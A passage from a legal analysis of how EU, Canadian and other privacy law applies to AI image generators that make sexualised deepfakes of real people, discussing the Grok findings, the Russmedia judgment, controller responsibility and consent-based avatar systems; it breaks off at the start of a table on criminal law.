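If a user asks for a picture of a named celebrity undressed and the result looks nothing like her, the prompt is still personal data because it relates to her. According to the Canadian findings, xAI's privacy policy states that the company may collect prompts, uploaded files and Grok's outputs. If the company stores the picture with the prompt, or the user posts it under her name, the name links the picture to her despite the poor likeness. A copy that circulates without her name, and that nobody would recognise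 as her, is probably not her personal data.

### When the picture is also sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing certain kinds of personal data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The list, reproduced in the CJEU's *Schrems v Meta* (2024), includes data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely.

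Under the GDPR, a photograph of a face becomes biometric data only when somebody processes it with specific technical means that allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. A phone does this when it unlocks by comparing its owner's face with a stored template. An image generator comes closer to this than a photo album does, because it may analyse a face in detail in order to preserve it, as Grok Imagine did. But the analysis serves to redraw the person, not to establish who they are, so editing alone probably doesn't make the photograph biometric data.

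However, a developer that blocked sexual images of real people by comparing every upload with a database of known faces would be processing biometric data to identify people, including many whom nobody was trying to harm. It would need an Article 9 exception to do so.

Whether invented sexual content concerns a person's sex life is a harder question. A developer could argue that it does not, because the depicted person never did what the picture shows, and a viewer who knows it is generated learns nothing about them. Many of the Grok pictures only put women in bikinis, and even a real beach photograph reveals nothing about anyone's sex life. The developer could add that Article 9 exists to prevent the exposure of intimate facts, and that these pictures expose none.

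The wording of Article 9 supports the other answer. Data about a sex life only have to "concern" it, whereas data about religion or politics have to "reveal" something. *Russmedia* also supports it. Lewis Silkin (2025) explains that, under the ruling, information that indirectly reveals something about a person's sex life falls under Article 9, and that the court applied this to an untrue advertisement. In the extracts that the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights published as *CJEU Case C-492/23*, the judges stressed the GDPR's aim of a high level of protection for fundamental rights. Protecting people only when a sexual claim about them is accurate would defeat that aim, because a false claim can lead to the loss of a job or a relationship just as a true one can.

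The second answer is stronger for realistic pornography. A company could argue that the Romanian advertisement made a factual claim that readers were supposed to believe, while a picture that Grok produces in a public thread is openly artificial, but that distinction is weak once the picture has left the thread. For bikini pictures, the Article 9 argument is much less convincing, and a regulator would have a stronger case under the GDPR's general rules, which apply anyway.

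Canadian law largely avoids the problem because it has no closed list of sensitive information and judges sensitivity in context. The Canadian commissioner found sexualised deepfakes sensitive because they are deeply invasive and show people in vulnerable states. The findings also describe the images as "disclosing" personal physical characteristics, though the word fits poorly when a machine made up those characteristics. The conclusion does not depend on that word, since the invasion and the risk of harm are the same whether the characteristics are real or invented.

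An uploaded photograph can be sensitive even if the output is not. In AI Forensics' example of an image edited to remove a Muslim woman's hijab, the original photograph probably reveals her religion.

### The upload, the training images and the model

A generator can handle personal data before it produces a picture, too. The simplest case is a photograph that a user uploads. European regulators have long held that personal data can take any form, including photographs and videos, as Korff (2014) noted in a commentary on their 2007 opinion. An editing tool therefore processes personal data even if a filter then refuses the request. This means a company gains much less from arguing that an edited photograph is only fiction.

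Developers train generators on very large collections of pictures. Pictures that show identifiable people are personal data while the developer collects and uses them, whatever happens to the model afterwards.

Trained models are harder to classify. A model consists of numbers adjusted during training, but it may be able to produce a recognisable likeness of someone whose pictures it was trained on. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether such a model is itself personal data. The EDPB answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which covers AI models in general. Under the opinion, models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and the authorities have to assess each claim of anonymity on its facts.

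A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training material directly from it is insignificant, and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant too. Both must be assessed against all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A developer therefore needs documents to support its claim that a model is anonymous, such as records of how it limited the personal data in the training set or how well the model resists attacks.

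In a passage quoted in datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*, the EDPB says that a model designed to provide personal data about people in its training material cannot be anonymous. Its example is a model fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to mimic that voice. The same must be true of a model fine-tuned on photographs of one woman to generate her face on demand. The model file would be her personal data even before anyone used it to make a picture.

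It is less clear whether general-purpose generators contain personal data. If a model produces a good likeness of a film star from the name alone, it must have learned the likeness in training, which is strong evidence that a query can extract personal data. But when a user uploads a photograph of a neighbour, the likeness comes from the upload, so the result is no evidence either way about whether the model contains data about the neighbour. The same model could therefore hold personal data about thousands of celebrities but none about most of the private individuals whom people use it to digitally undress.

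Whether a model contains personal data matters most when its developer trained it unlawfully. If personal data remain in the model and another company deploys it, the authorities should consider whether that company appropriately checked how the developer obtained the data. If the developer made the model truly anonymous before deployment, the unlawful training should not affect the lawfulness of the model's later use. The EDPB adds that the GDPR still applies to any personal data that a company collects during deployment. An anonymous model would therefore not exempt a company from the GDPR when it handles photographs that its users upload.

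### Has the EU changed the definition?

The GDPR's definition of personal data, in Article 4(1), has not changed, although the European Commission tried to amend it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, which would have added a paragraph to the definition. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Commission said the addition was meant to take account of the judgment in *EDPS v SRB*. Under the new paragraph, information would not necessarily have been personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person.

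Under the Commission's draft, which went further than the judgment, information would not have become personal data for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify the person. A company that returned an edited photograph to a user who knew the woman in it could have argued more strongly that the picture was not personal data for the company. The change would have made little difference to a picture posted publicly under her name.

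The EDPB, the EDPS and member states opposed the proposal, and a compromise draft of 20 February 2026, three days before the Statement, removed the new definition. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October. That position keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In a working paper from earlier in the year, the Council had suggested moving the "means reasonably likely" test from the GDPR's introductory recitals into its binding articles, and asking the EDPB for an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents identification.

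None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has given two committees joint responsibility for the file, according to its *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, and negotiations with the governments cannot start until Parliament has its own position. Parliament had no position when White wrote on 22 October, and on 17 November *Digitaler Omnibus*, from the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR amendments as planned. Until Parliament and the governments agree on a text, the definition that the CJEU applied in *EDPS v SRB* remains in force.

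## Who is responsible: the developer, the platform or the user?

A company that runs an image generator is usually responsible under privacy law for the pictures it produces of real people, even when a user wrote the prompt. A user who publishes such a picture is normally responsible too, and the social network that displays it probably is. The main gap is models that people download and run on their own computers, because privacy law may impose no duties on anyone towards the person depicted.

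### The companies' argument in Canada

X Corp. and xAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) that they did not have to get consent from the people shown in sexualised deepfakes, because users bear "primary responsibility" for what they generate. X Corp. argued that when someone tells @Grok to make a picture, that user initiates and determines any handling of personal information. xAI argued that the person who typed the prompt is the one who collects, uses or discloses the information.

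Both companies added that users act for "personal" and "artistic" purposes. Canada's privacy law, PIPEDA, exempts individuals who handle information only for personal or domestic purposes, and organisations that handle it only for journalistic, artistic or literary purposes.

The argument that users are responsible has some force. Users, not xAI's staff, chose which women to undress in the images, and xAI's rules prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. Privacy law does not normally hold camera manufacturers responsible for the photographs their customers take.

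The OPC rejected the argument because PIPEDA covers any organisation that collects, uses or discloses personal information in the course of commercial activity. Users supply the prompt and the photograph, but the companies collect them under their own privacy policies and make the picture possible with a tool they built, host and offer commercially. The OPC therefore held both companies accountable for the content, including for making sure that the depicted person had consented.

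The OPC accepted that checking consent may be impractical on a general-purpose social network, but it held that operational difficulties do not reduce a company's obligations, particularly when the company created those difficulties.

The comparison with a camera fails because a camera manufacturer never receives the photograph. xAI received the pictures users wanted to edit, and its system produced the results. Samra, of the law firm Gowling WLG, concludes that developers and platforms cannot avoid accountability by presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries. That is right for companies like X Corp. and xAI, but the OPC's reasoning is much weaker against a company that only wrote the software and never handles users' pictures.

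### Does the same answer hold under the GDPR?

Under the GDPR, responsibility depends instead on who the controller is, meaning whoever decides the purposes and means of the processing. Several people or organisations can be joint controllers. *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) explains that they do not have to make their decisions together or carry equal responsibility. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and under its instructions, as a payroll firm does for an employer. Processors have some duties of their own, such as keeping the data secure, but the controller must have a legal ground for the processing and respond to the people concerned.

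A company could therefore argue that the user decides the purpose, a sexual picture of one particular woman, and that it is only a processor carrying out the user's instruction. This argument is weak in Grok's case. xAI decides which model edits the photograph, which requests to refuse and what to store. It also has its own purpose, to run and improve a service it sells. The CJEU has held that anyone who influences processing for their own purposes, and so helps to determine its purposes and means, may be a controller. The commissioner's conclusion should therefore also hold under the GDPR, although the user can be a joint controller with the company.

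A Dutch judge rejected a similar defence on 26 March 2026. Offlimits, a nonprofit that combats online sexual abuse, had sued xAI, X Corp. and X's Irish company. The defendants argued that the user generates the picture and "uses Grok as a tool". In the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), the judge held that this did not prevent an injunction, because xAI controls what Grok can do and is the appropriate party to stop unlawful images. The judge banned xAI from using Grok to undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €10 million. The Star's *Dutch court orders xAI, Grok not to create, distribute non-consensual sex images* (2026) called the decision one of the first in which a judge had considered xAI's responsibility for such tools.

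As Golunova (2026) explains in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, the ruling in practice requires both X and xAI to prevent unlawful outputs, even though third parties write the prompts. But the judge did not decide whether xAI is itself liable for the pictures alongside the users. The judge noted that xAI's privacy policy names the company as controller for people in the Netherlands, but only when deciding whether a Dutch court could hear the case. The ruling is therefore better evidence that a court can order a developer to act than that the developer is legally responsible for each picture.

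### The household exemption

The GDPR has its own version of the "personal purposes" argument, the household exemption, which excludes an individual's purely personal or household activity from the regulation.

The EDPB explained the limits of this exemption in its October 2026 statement on smart glasses. Someone who wears the glasses and shares a video only with a friend or relative is exempt, but someone who posts the video on a public social media account, or films for professional or political purposes, becomes a controller or joint controller.

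The exemption covers only the individual. Under recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for someone else's personal activity. The EDPB applied this to the makers of smart glasses and the suppliers of linked AI services. In one of its examples, an AI service answers the wearer's question by analysing a picture from the glasses' camera that includes other people. The supplier may then be a controller, and if so it should not rely on the wearer to meet the supplier's obligations, such as informing the people in view.

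An image generator that edits an uploaded photograph is in a very similar position, because a company's system analyses a picture of a third person at a customer's request. The case for holding the company responsible is arguably stronger, since the generator also creates new and possibly harmful information about that person. But the EDPB called its statement preliminary, and it treated makers and suppliers as controllers only where they help decide the purposes and means of processing. A manufacturer whose glasses never send it any data would have a much better defence than xAI.

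It is less clear whether the exemption covers someone who secretly makes a sexual picture of a colleague and shows it to nobody. It probably does, because a picture that never leaves the user's possession looks like a purely personal activity. But the EDPB wants the exemption read narrowly and cites *Ryneš*, in which the CJEU refused it to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. A regulator could argue that using a colleague's photograph in this way also extends beyond the user's private life. Even if the exemption applies, the user may still be liable under criminal law.

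### What Russmedia had to check

The *Russmedia* judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) of 2 December 2025 (case C-492/23) extends responsibility to a company that only published what a user had written. In August 2018 an unidentified person posted a false advertisement for a woman's sexual services on Publi24, a Romanian classifieds website owned by Russmedia. Russmedia removed the advertisement within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, according to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025). A second court then ruled for Russmedia on the ground that it merely hosted the advertisement, and a third asked the CJEU for guidance.

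The CJEU held that Russmedia was a controller, and *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment* (Korpisaari, 2026) notes that such an operator can share that role with the user who posts. The advertisement had reached the public only through Russmedia's website. The company's terms let it copy, modify and pass on users' content, which the judges took as a sign that it published for its own commercial purposes. It also decided how the site presented and organised advertisements, and let users post them anonymously.

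Because the advertisement contained sensitive data, Russmedia should have acted before publishing it. A marketplace in its position has to identify advertisements with such data and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies. It also has to take measures to stop other websites from copying such advertisements, though Woods points out that it is not strictly liable if somebody copies them anyway.

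EU law normally protects a host from liability for users' content if the host does not know the content is illegal and removes it promptly after finding out. Russmedia, which had reacted within an hour, had a good claim to this protection. But the CJEU held that the protection could not limit Russmedia's duties under the GDPR, because it came from the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, which excludes matters covered by data protection law.

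Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, the court's adviser in the case, had proposed the milder solution of separating the company's activities and treating it as only a processor for the contents of advertisements. Michael FitzGerald criticises the judges for rejecting this with little explanation (*Judicial De-Simplification*, Verfassungsblog, 2025).

### Does this reach a social network with its own generator?

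The Russmedia judgment probably applies beyond advertisements. The features that made Russmedia a controller are common online, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) struggled to think of a platform for user-generated content that would not count as a controller. Cisse and O'Connell (2026), in *EU – Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms?*, found little in the judgment that limits its reasoning to advertisements, though they expect the court to consider its scope again.

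Hamburg's data protection authority takes a middle position in *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (2026). It applies the Russmedia judgment to social networks that spread personal content in their own interest, for example by ranking posts to suit their business. But it would not generally require them to check private users' posts before publication, because this could delay or block lawful speech. It considers advance checks appropriate for purely commercial accounts and, to some extent, for accounts run by organisations.

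This distinction matters for Grok because xAI operates the @Grok account, which it told the OPC is in many ways "like any other user account on X". If so, it is a company's account, not a private person's, and the Hamburg authority's main reason for sparing private users applies less strongly. xAI could reply that @Grok merely expresses what a private user asked for, which is a fair point about a political cartoon but a weak one about a stranger's request to undress someone.

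The most detailed objections come from Daphne Keller, a Stanford researcher and former Google lawyer. *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* (Keller, 2026) argues that a platform cannot find the worst posts without examining all of them, which is the general monitoring that EU law forbids. The CJEU said that the checks were not general monitoring but did not explain why. Keller also warns that identity checks would end anonymity for people who need it, and that cautious platforms would delete lawful posts. Small companies would struggle most with the cost. Russmedia was a small company and did not file a brief with the CJEU.

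The monitoring objection is much weaker for a built-in generator than for ordinary posts. The company's software already processes every prompt and produces every picture, and xAI told the OPC that it filters both. Checking a picture before @Grok posts it would not require X to read anyone else's posts. The objection about lawful speech is stronger, because political opinions are also sensitive data under the GDPR. A platform that applied *Russmedia* mechanically might block a satirical picture of a politician at a rally.

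In a second article, *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts*, Keller (2026) considers ways to narrow the judgment and finds none entirely convincing on its own. One argument is that the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has replaced the directive's rules on hosting, applies "without prejudice" to the GDPR, whereas the directive did not apply to data protection questions at all. A court could use the new wording to restore some of the hosts' protection, but the Hamburg authority and the law firm Loschelder (2026) both expect the result to stay the same.

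A German case may settle part of this. The politician Renate Künast sued Meta over a meme that combined her picture with an invented quotation. Meta removed the meme after she reported it but refused to block similar ones. According to Loschelder, she won in the lower courts, and Germany's highest civil court then paused the case to wait for the *Russmedia* judgment. Woods notes that British courts may take that judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

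### One request, four arrangements

Suppose a man in the EU has a photograph of a colleague and asks a generator for a realistic picture of her in her underwear. He might then post the generated picture on a social network. Which organisations are responsible depends on how he accesses the generator.

| Arrangement | Probable controller for making the picture | Probable controller for publishing it |
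|---|---|---|
| Standalone app | The app's operator | The man and the network |
| Generator built into a social network | The network, the developer or both | The man and the network, plus the developer if its account posts the picture |
| Business using a developer's API | The business | The man and the network |
| Open-weight model at home | Nobody, if his purpose is purely personal | The man and the network |

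If the man uses Grok's separate app, his own use may be exempt while he keeps the picture to himself. xAI still needs a legal ground for editing the colleague's photograph and has to respond if she asks about it, though she may never learn that the picture exists. xAI can't pass these duties to another company, because it developed the model, runs the app and receives the photograph.

**A generator built into a social network.** People can use Grok inside X in two ways. The first is the Grok on X chatbot, which X Corp. provides using xAI's technology. X is probably a controller because it decided to offer the chatbot to its users. In Europe, the controller would be the Irish company that operates the network there. xAI would be a joint controller if it also used the photographs for its own purposes, such as improving its model, and a processor if it only followed X's instructions.

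The second route is the @Grok account. If the man makes his request in a public thread, the picture appears there automatically, so he can't rely on the household exemption. xAI produces and posts the picture, and X displays it. The man, xAI and X can all be joint controllers, and X's share of the responsibility depends on how broadly *Russmedia* applies.

The "Edit Image" button sent users from X to the standalone service. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the CJEU held that an online shop with an embedded Facebook "Like" button was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By the same logic, X could be responsible for passing the colleague's photograph to Grok but not for the editing. But because users could move so easily between the services, the Amsterdam judge also banned X from offering Grok on the network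 for as long as Grok breached the order on undressing people.

**A business using an API.** An API lets one company's software use another's, and xAI sells access to Grok this way. If the man uses a photo-editing app built on an API, the app's owner is the controller because it decides what the service is for and who can use it. The developer can be a processor if it handles the photographs only on the owner's instructions, under the contract that the GDPR requires. If the developer keeps the photographs to train its next model, it becomes a controller for that use.

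The owner cannot just refer the colleague to the developer, because the GDPR allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. But the developer may know far more than the owner about what the model will produce, so the company with most of the legal duties may have the least technical control. The OPC counted xAI's API sales as evidence of commercial activity, but its findings cover only Grok's own three routes and do not settle xAI's duties for pictures made in its customers' apps.

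**An open-weight model at home.** The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file of numbers that makes up the model, so anyone can download and run it without the developer's involvement. The colleague's photograph never leaves the man's computer, so no company receives her data. If he keeps the result to himself, he is probably exempt from the GDPR. She has no organisation to complain to under the GDPR in that case, unless she can show that the developer trained the model on her pictures.

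Recital 18 doesn't close this gap, because it preserves the duties only of companies that are already controllers or processors. A regulator could try to extend *Russmedia* to this developer. The judges in that case reasoned that the company had helped to determine the means of publication by making its marketplace available, and a developer also makes a model available and chooses what it can do. But Russmedia published the advertisement on its own website, whereas this developer takes no part in the editing and doesn't know about it. The Canadian reply has the same limit, because it relied on the companies collecting the pictures and hosting the tool. The Statement's signatories address organisations that develop generators, but a data protection authority would have little to enforce against this developer over the colleague's picture. Criminal law or the EU's separate ban on nudification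 systems might still apply.

If the man posts the picture, he becomes a controller, and the network may become one too. The network is usually easier to find, especially if he posts anonymously. If he sends the picture to only one friend, the household exemption may still cover him, and the colleague would then have to rely on other laws.

The position changes if somebody publishes a model fine-tuned to depict one particular woman, because the model file itself is her personal data. Offering it to strangers is not a household activity, so the person who publishes it is a controller. By the reasoning in *Russmedia*, the website that hosts the file may also be a controller, in which case she could pursue an organisation before anyone uses the model to make a picture.

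## When is it lawful to generate a picture of a real person?

Generating a picture of a real person is often lawful, and the Statement does not ask companies to stop. Its signatories object to harmful pictures and leave existing law to determine exactly which pictures are unlawful. Under the GDPR, a company can usually rely on its own or its user's legitimate interests to generate a harmless picture, but it will almost always need the depicted person's explicit consent to generate realistic pornography. Canadian law requires consent by default and also asks whether a reasonable person would find the purpose appropriate.

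### What the GDPR asks for

An invented picture of an identifiable person is normally personal data under the GDPR, so a company needs at least one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 to generate it. The company can't rely on its contract with the user to generate a picture of someone else, because the contract ground covers only contracts with the person whose data is being handled. Consent must also come from the depicted person, so a user can't give it for a colleague. That person must consent freely, for a specific purpose and with enough information, and can withdraw consent later.

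Most companies will therefore rely on legitimate interests. The EDPB (2024) explained how this ground applies to AI models in its opinion for the Irish regulator. The company must first identify an interest, its own or someone else's, that is lawful, clearly stated and real. The processing must then be necessary, which it isn't if a less intrusive method would work just as well. Finally, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest.

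That last step, the balancing test, decides most hard cases. The company has to consider how likely and serious the harm is, whether the person is a child, and whether they could reasonably expect this use of their data. Mentioning the use in a privacy policy does not by itself make it expected. The person can also object on grounds relating to their situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

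Processing sensitive data also requires one of the exceptions in Article 9, and legitimate interests is not among them. A company that runs a generator could realistically rely on only two: the person has given explicit consent, or the person has manifestly made the information public, as a politician does with party membership.

### Training on photographs

Developers usually have no contact with the people in the pictures they collect for training. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 30 October, treat consent as mostly unworkable for this reason. Posting a photograph on an open website does not count as consent to training, even if the site does nothing to keep scrapers out. Private developers therefore often rely on legitimate interests.

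A developer of a general-purpose model cannot list every future use, so the EDPB recommends that the developer describe its objective, for example whether the model is for sale or for research. To show necessity, the developer may have to narrow what it collects or use synthetic pictures. In the balancing test, the EDPB counts the possibility of deepfakes against the developer. It also points out that a person's data is hard to delete from a trained model, so a later objection is much less useful than an early one.

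The developer can improve its position in the balancing test by leaving particularly intrusive websites out of its training data or by letting people opt out before training begins. But according to the EDPB, measures that the GDPR already requires don't count as extra protection.

The purpose of the scraping must also be lawful. The draft cites the Statement in a footnote to this requirement, so a non-binding declaration already appears in draft guidance on a binding law. A developer that scraped photographs of women to build a nudification tool would probably fail this requirement, before the balancing test.

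Sensitive data are harder to deal with, because any large collection of web pictures will include people at prayer, in hospital or at a political rally. The EDPB suggests that a developer may be able to rely on *GC and Others*, a CJEU judgment about search engines, if the sensitive data are only an incidental and residual part of the dataset and the developer takes measures to prevent their collection and spread. A developer that deliberately collected pornography of identifiable people would struggle to show that those data were incidental.

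### The upload and the output

When a user uploads a friend's photograph, the company receives data about someone it may have no relationship with. It can easily justify analysing the photograph to screen the request, since it has a legitimate interest in preventing abuse and can't check a picture without processing it. Whether it can justify the edit depends on what the user wants. Keeping the photograph to train the next model is a separate purpose that the friend is much less likely to expect, so the company could have a legal ground for the edit but none for the training.

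The generated picture needs its own justification because it contains new information about the friend. Even if it is acceptable to upload a photograph that she posted publicly, the picture made from it may be unlawful.

No company can weigh millions of requests individually, so it has to decide which types of request to accept. When authorities judge how likely harm is, they may consider whether the company has taken measures against misuse, and the EDPB gives limits on making deepfakes as an example. Weak measures could therefore undermine the company's claim to legitimate interests for the whole editing service, including the harmless requests.

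### A family photograph and a humiliated colleague

Suppose a woman uploads a damaged wedding photograph from 1970 and asks an image generator to repair and colour it. Her aunt, a bridesmaid in the picture, is still alive, so the GDPR applies. Its household exemption probably covers the woman but not the company that runs the generator.

The company passes all three steps for the edit. The niece's interest in preserving a family memory is lawful, clear and real, and so is the company's interest in selling the service. The software has to process the aunt's face to repair it, so the processing is necessary, though keeping the photograph for years is not. The aunt would hardly be surprised that a niece had an old picture restored, and the likely harm is close to zero.

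If the photograph shows a religious ceremony, it arguably reveals the aunt's faith, and on a strict reading of Article 9 the company would need her explicit consent. The CJEU's broad approach to sensitive data in *Russmedia* makes that reading hard to dismiss. Requiring explicit consent for such an innocent request would be strange, and a regulator is very unlikely to take action, but the company would be relying on the regulator's good sense more than on the text of Article 9.

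Suppose a man uploads a colleague's portrait from their employer's website and asks an image generator for a realistic picture of her in tears as security guards march her out of the office. If he wants to harass her, his interest is not lawful. The company behind the generator could point to its own lawful interest in offering a creative tool, but it can offer that tool without making this picture. The balance is also clearly against the company, because the colleague supplied the portrait for work and would not expect this use, and the picture could damage her reputation and working life.

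The outcome changes if she has agreed to the picture as a joke for her leaving party. The company receives the same portrait and prompt in both cases, so it has to either find out whether she agreed or refuse some harmless jokes.

If the user asks for pornography of a real woman instead, the better view is that the invented sexual content counts as data about her sex life. In that case, the company cannot rely on legitimate interests alone and would need her explicit consent. The operative part of *Russmedia*, as published by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), requires an advertiser to "demonstrate" such consent before a marketplace publishes somebody else's sensitive data. If courts apply the same standard to generators, having the user tick a box will not be enough. Woods suggests that platforms could pass some of the checking on to users through their terms of service, but concedes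 that some users might abuse this.

### The two Canadian tests

Under Canada's PIPEDA, an organisation normally needs consent, as the law has no general ground of legitimate interests. The form of consent depends on the circumstances. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) generally requires express consent, meaning clearly stated agreement, when the information is sensitive, the use is outside the person's reasonable expectations, or a meaningful risk of significant harm remains.

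Sexualised deepfakes met all three conditions, given how invasive they are and how much harm they can do. The OPC reasoned that people would not expect this use of their pictures, because they post them for unrelated purposes, such as showing friends a holiday, and somebody else may have posted them. X Corp. and xAI had no process for obtaining anyone's consent, which was enough on its own to break the law.

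The second test applies even where a person has consented. Under subsection 5(3) of PIPEDA, an organisation's purpose in handling someone's information must be one that a reasonable person would find appropriate in the circumstances. The OPC used four factors that the Federal Court had set out in *Turner v. Telus Communications*:

1. how sensitive the information is
2. whether the organisation has a legitimate need or a genuine business interest
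3. whether it could achieve the same ends in a less invasive way, at comparable cost and with comparable benefits
4. whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefits

On the second factor, the OPC accepted that image generation served both businesses, since xAI exists to provide AI services and X Corp. exists to connect users, advertisers and creators. But the OPC held that this interest did not extend to a tool that allows non-consensual sexualised deepfakes. The companies had said they never intended to produce such pictures, which made it hard for them to claim a business need for doing so.

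The third factor also went against them. The OPC found that they could have built strong safeguards before launch and still offered image editing at a comparable cost, though it gave no figure for that cost. On the fourth factor, it considered the harm, the missing consent process and the ineffective safeguards, and found that the harm clearly outweighed the benefits.

Difficulty verifying consent was no defence, because the companies' own choices had caused it. The OPC had already ruled that pornography websites need rigorous measures to ensure that everyone depicted in users' uploads has consented. If a company can't verify consent, it has to stop the generator from producing pictures that require it. This is sensible, because otherwise the risk would fall on the person depicted, who may never have used the product.

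The OPC's reasoning about purpose is more open to criticism. Neither company set out to make sexualised deepfakes, so the OPC in effect treated a foreseeable misuse of the tool as part of the tool's purpose. Read literally, its objection to a tool "capable of" producing such pictures would apply to every generator, because no filter is perfect. But its analysis is narrower, because it relied heavily on the companies' failure to assess the risk properly and act on it. A company with good safeguards and an occasional failure would have a much better case.

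The findings cover only sexualised deepfakes, but the same reasoning would probably require express consent for the picture of the humiliated colleague, because she would not expect it and it could seriously harm her. Implied consent might be enough for the wedding photograph, since PIPEDA accepts it for less sensitive uses, but the OPC has not said how a company could infer that an aunt who has never heard of the service consents.

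### Satire, art and journalism

The Statement does not mention satire, art or journalism, but Article 85 of the GDPR requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. Where necessary, they must create exemptions for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary work. These exemptions can cover most of the GDPR, including the requirement to have a legal ground and the extra rules on sensitive data.

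Countries have done this very differently. In Sweden, constitutional protections for the press and expression take priority over the GDPR. Britain, which kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, has a narrower exemption. It applies when a publisher reasonably believes that publication is in the public interest and that following the rule would be incompatible with the journalistic or artistic purpose. The same picture could therefore be exempt in Sweden but not in Britain.

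People who aren't professionals can also rely on the exemptions. In *Buivids* (2019), the CJEU considered the case of a man who had filmed police officers in a Latvian police station and posted the video on YouTube. It held that this could be journalism if his only aim was to inform the public or share opinions. A user who makes a realistic picture of a minister asleep in parliament, to mock the minister's attendance record, may have a similar claim. The claim would be weaker if the picture was meant to deceive viewers, because a fabricated news photograph doesn't inform the public.

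It is less clear whether the company that runs the generator can use the satirist's exemption. The OPC rejected a similar argument from X Corp. and xAI about their users' "artistic" purposes. A company has a better argument under the GDPR, because the balancing test lets it rely on other people's interests, including the user's interest in political expression. That argument should cover most caricatures of ministers but very few pictures of colleagues who are not public figures.

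Critics object that broad duties will lead companies to refuse lawful pictures, because a company can be fined for permitting an unlawful picture but usually risks only annoying a customer by refusing a lawful one. Keller made this point about platforms after *Russmedia*, and the EDPB itself recognises a risk to freedom of expression when companies use AI to block what people publish.

The objection is weak for non-consensual pornography, where a strict filter would block little expression of value. It is much stronger for the Statement's vaguer categories, defamatory and "other harmful" content, because software can't reliably tell smears from satire. Refusing to generate an image is milder than deleting a post, since the satirist can still draw the minister or use ordinary editing software. But those alternatives are less useful to people who can't draw, whom these tools helped most.

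OpenAI's video app Sora is an example of broad blocking. The actor Bryan Cranston complained after users made deepfakes of him without his consent. In October 2025, OpenAI, Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies announced stronger protections, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). By March 2026, OpenAI was taking measures to block all depictions of public figures who had not enrolled their own likeness. Such a rule protects actors, but it also means a satirist needs a politician's permission to mock them with Sora. The pressure came at least partly from the entertainment industry, so privacy law is not the only reason for such blocks.

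### Asking the depicted person first

Sora's enrolment system was one of the most developed attempts to build consent into a video generator. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes how it worked shortly before the app closed on 26 April 2026. Users recorded their appearance and voice to create a "character", decided who else could use it, and could withdraw that permission at any time. They could see and delete any video that included their character, even other people's unpublished drafts. An optional stricter setting limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance. The Decoder reported that users could also block political content.

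This comes close to what the GDPR means by consent. The depicted person acts for themselves, can limit the purpose and can change their mind. Access to drafts is particularly useful because most people whose likeness someone else has used never find out.

Google now offers a comparable feature, called an avatar. According to Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*, the account holder must be an adult and must record their own face and voice on a phone, with no other faces in the background. If they delete the avatar, Google removes the recordings and nobody can make new videos with it, but videos they have already published stay up. The help page lists the feature as unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In November 2026, Google (2026) made personal avatars free in its video editor, Google Vids.

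These systems work well for people who enrol, but they don't protect anyone else unless the company also blocks other ways of putting a real face into a video, which companies have been reluctant to do. Before Sora closed, OpenAI let users upload photographs of family and friends after attesting that the people shown had consented. It applied stricter limits to these videos than to those made with characters, but a vindictive former partner could still attest falsely.

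Google similarly told users, when it introduced avatars in Gemini, that they could keep uploading photographs instead. Google Vids also began building custom avatars from a photograph alone, as Mehta (2026) reports in *Creating your own avatar in Google Vids just got a lot easier*. A live recording is fairly good evidence that the person on camera is taking part, but a photograph shows only that the user has a copy of it.

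## What do criminal law and the EU ban on nudification systems add?

Criminal law mostly deals with the person who makes or shares a sexual picture, while the EU's new ban deals mainly with the company that supplies the tool. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It covers realistic nudity and sexual acts but not bikini pictures. Bikini pictures made up much of what Grok posted, so privacy law still matters for them.

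### Making, sharing and supplying the tool

The Statement correctly says that creating NCII can be a crime, but many laws punish only sharing it. Of the five laws compared here, only the English one covers someone who makes an image without sharing it.

| Law | Is making the picture enough? | Must prosecutors prove intent to cause distress? | Is there an offence for toolmakers? |
|---|---|---|---|
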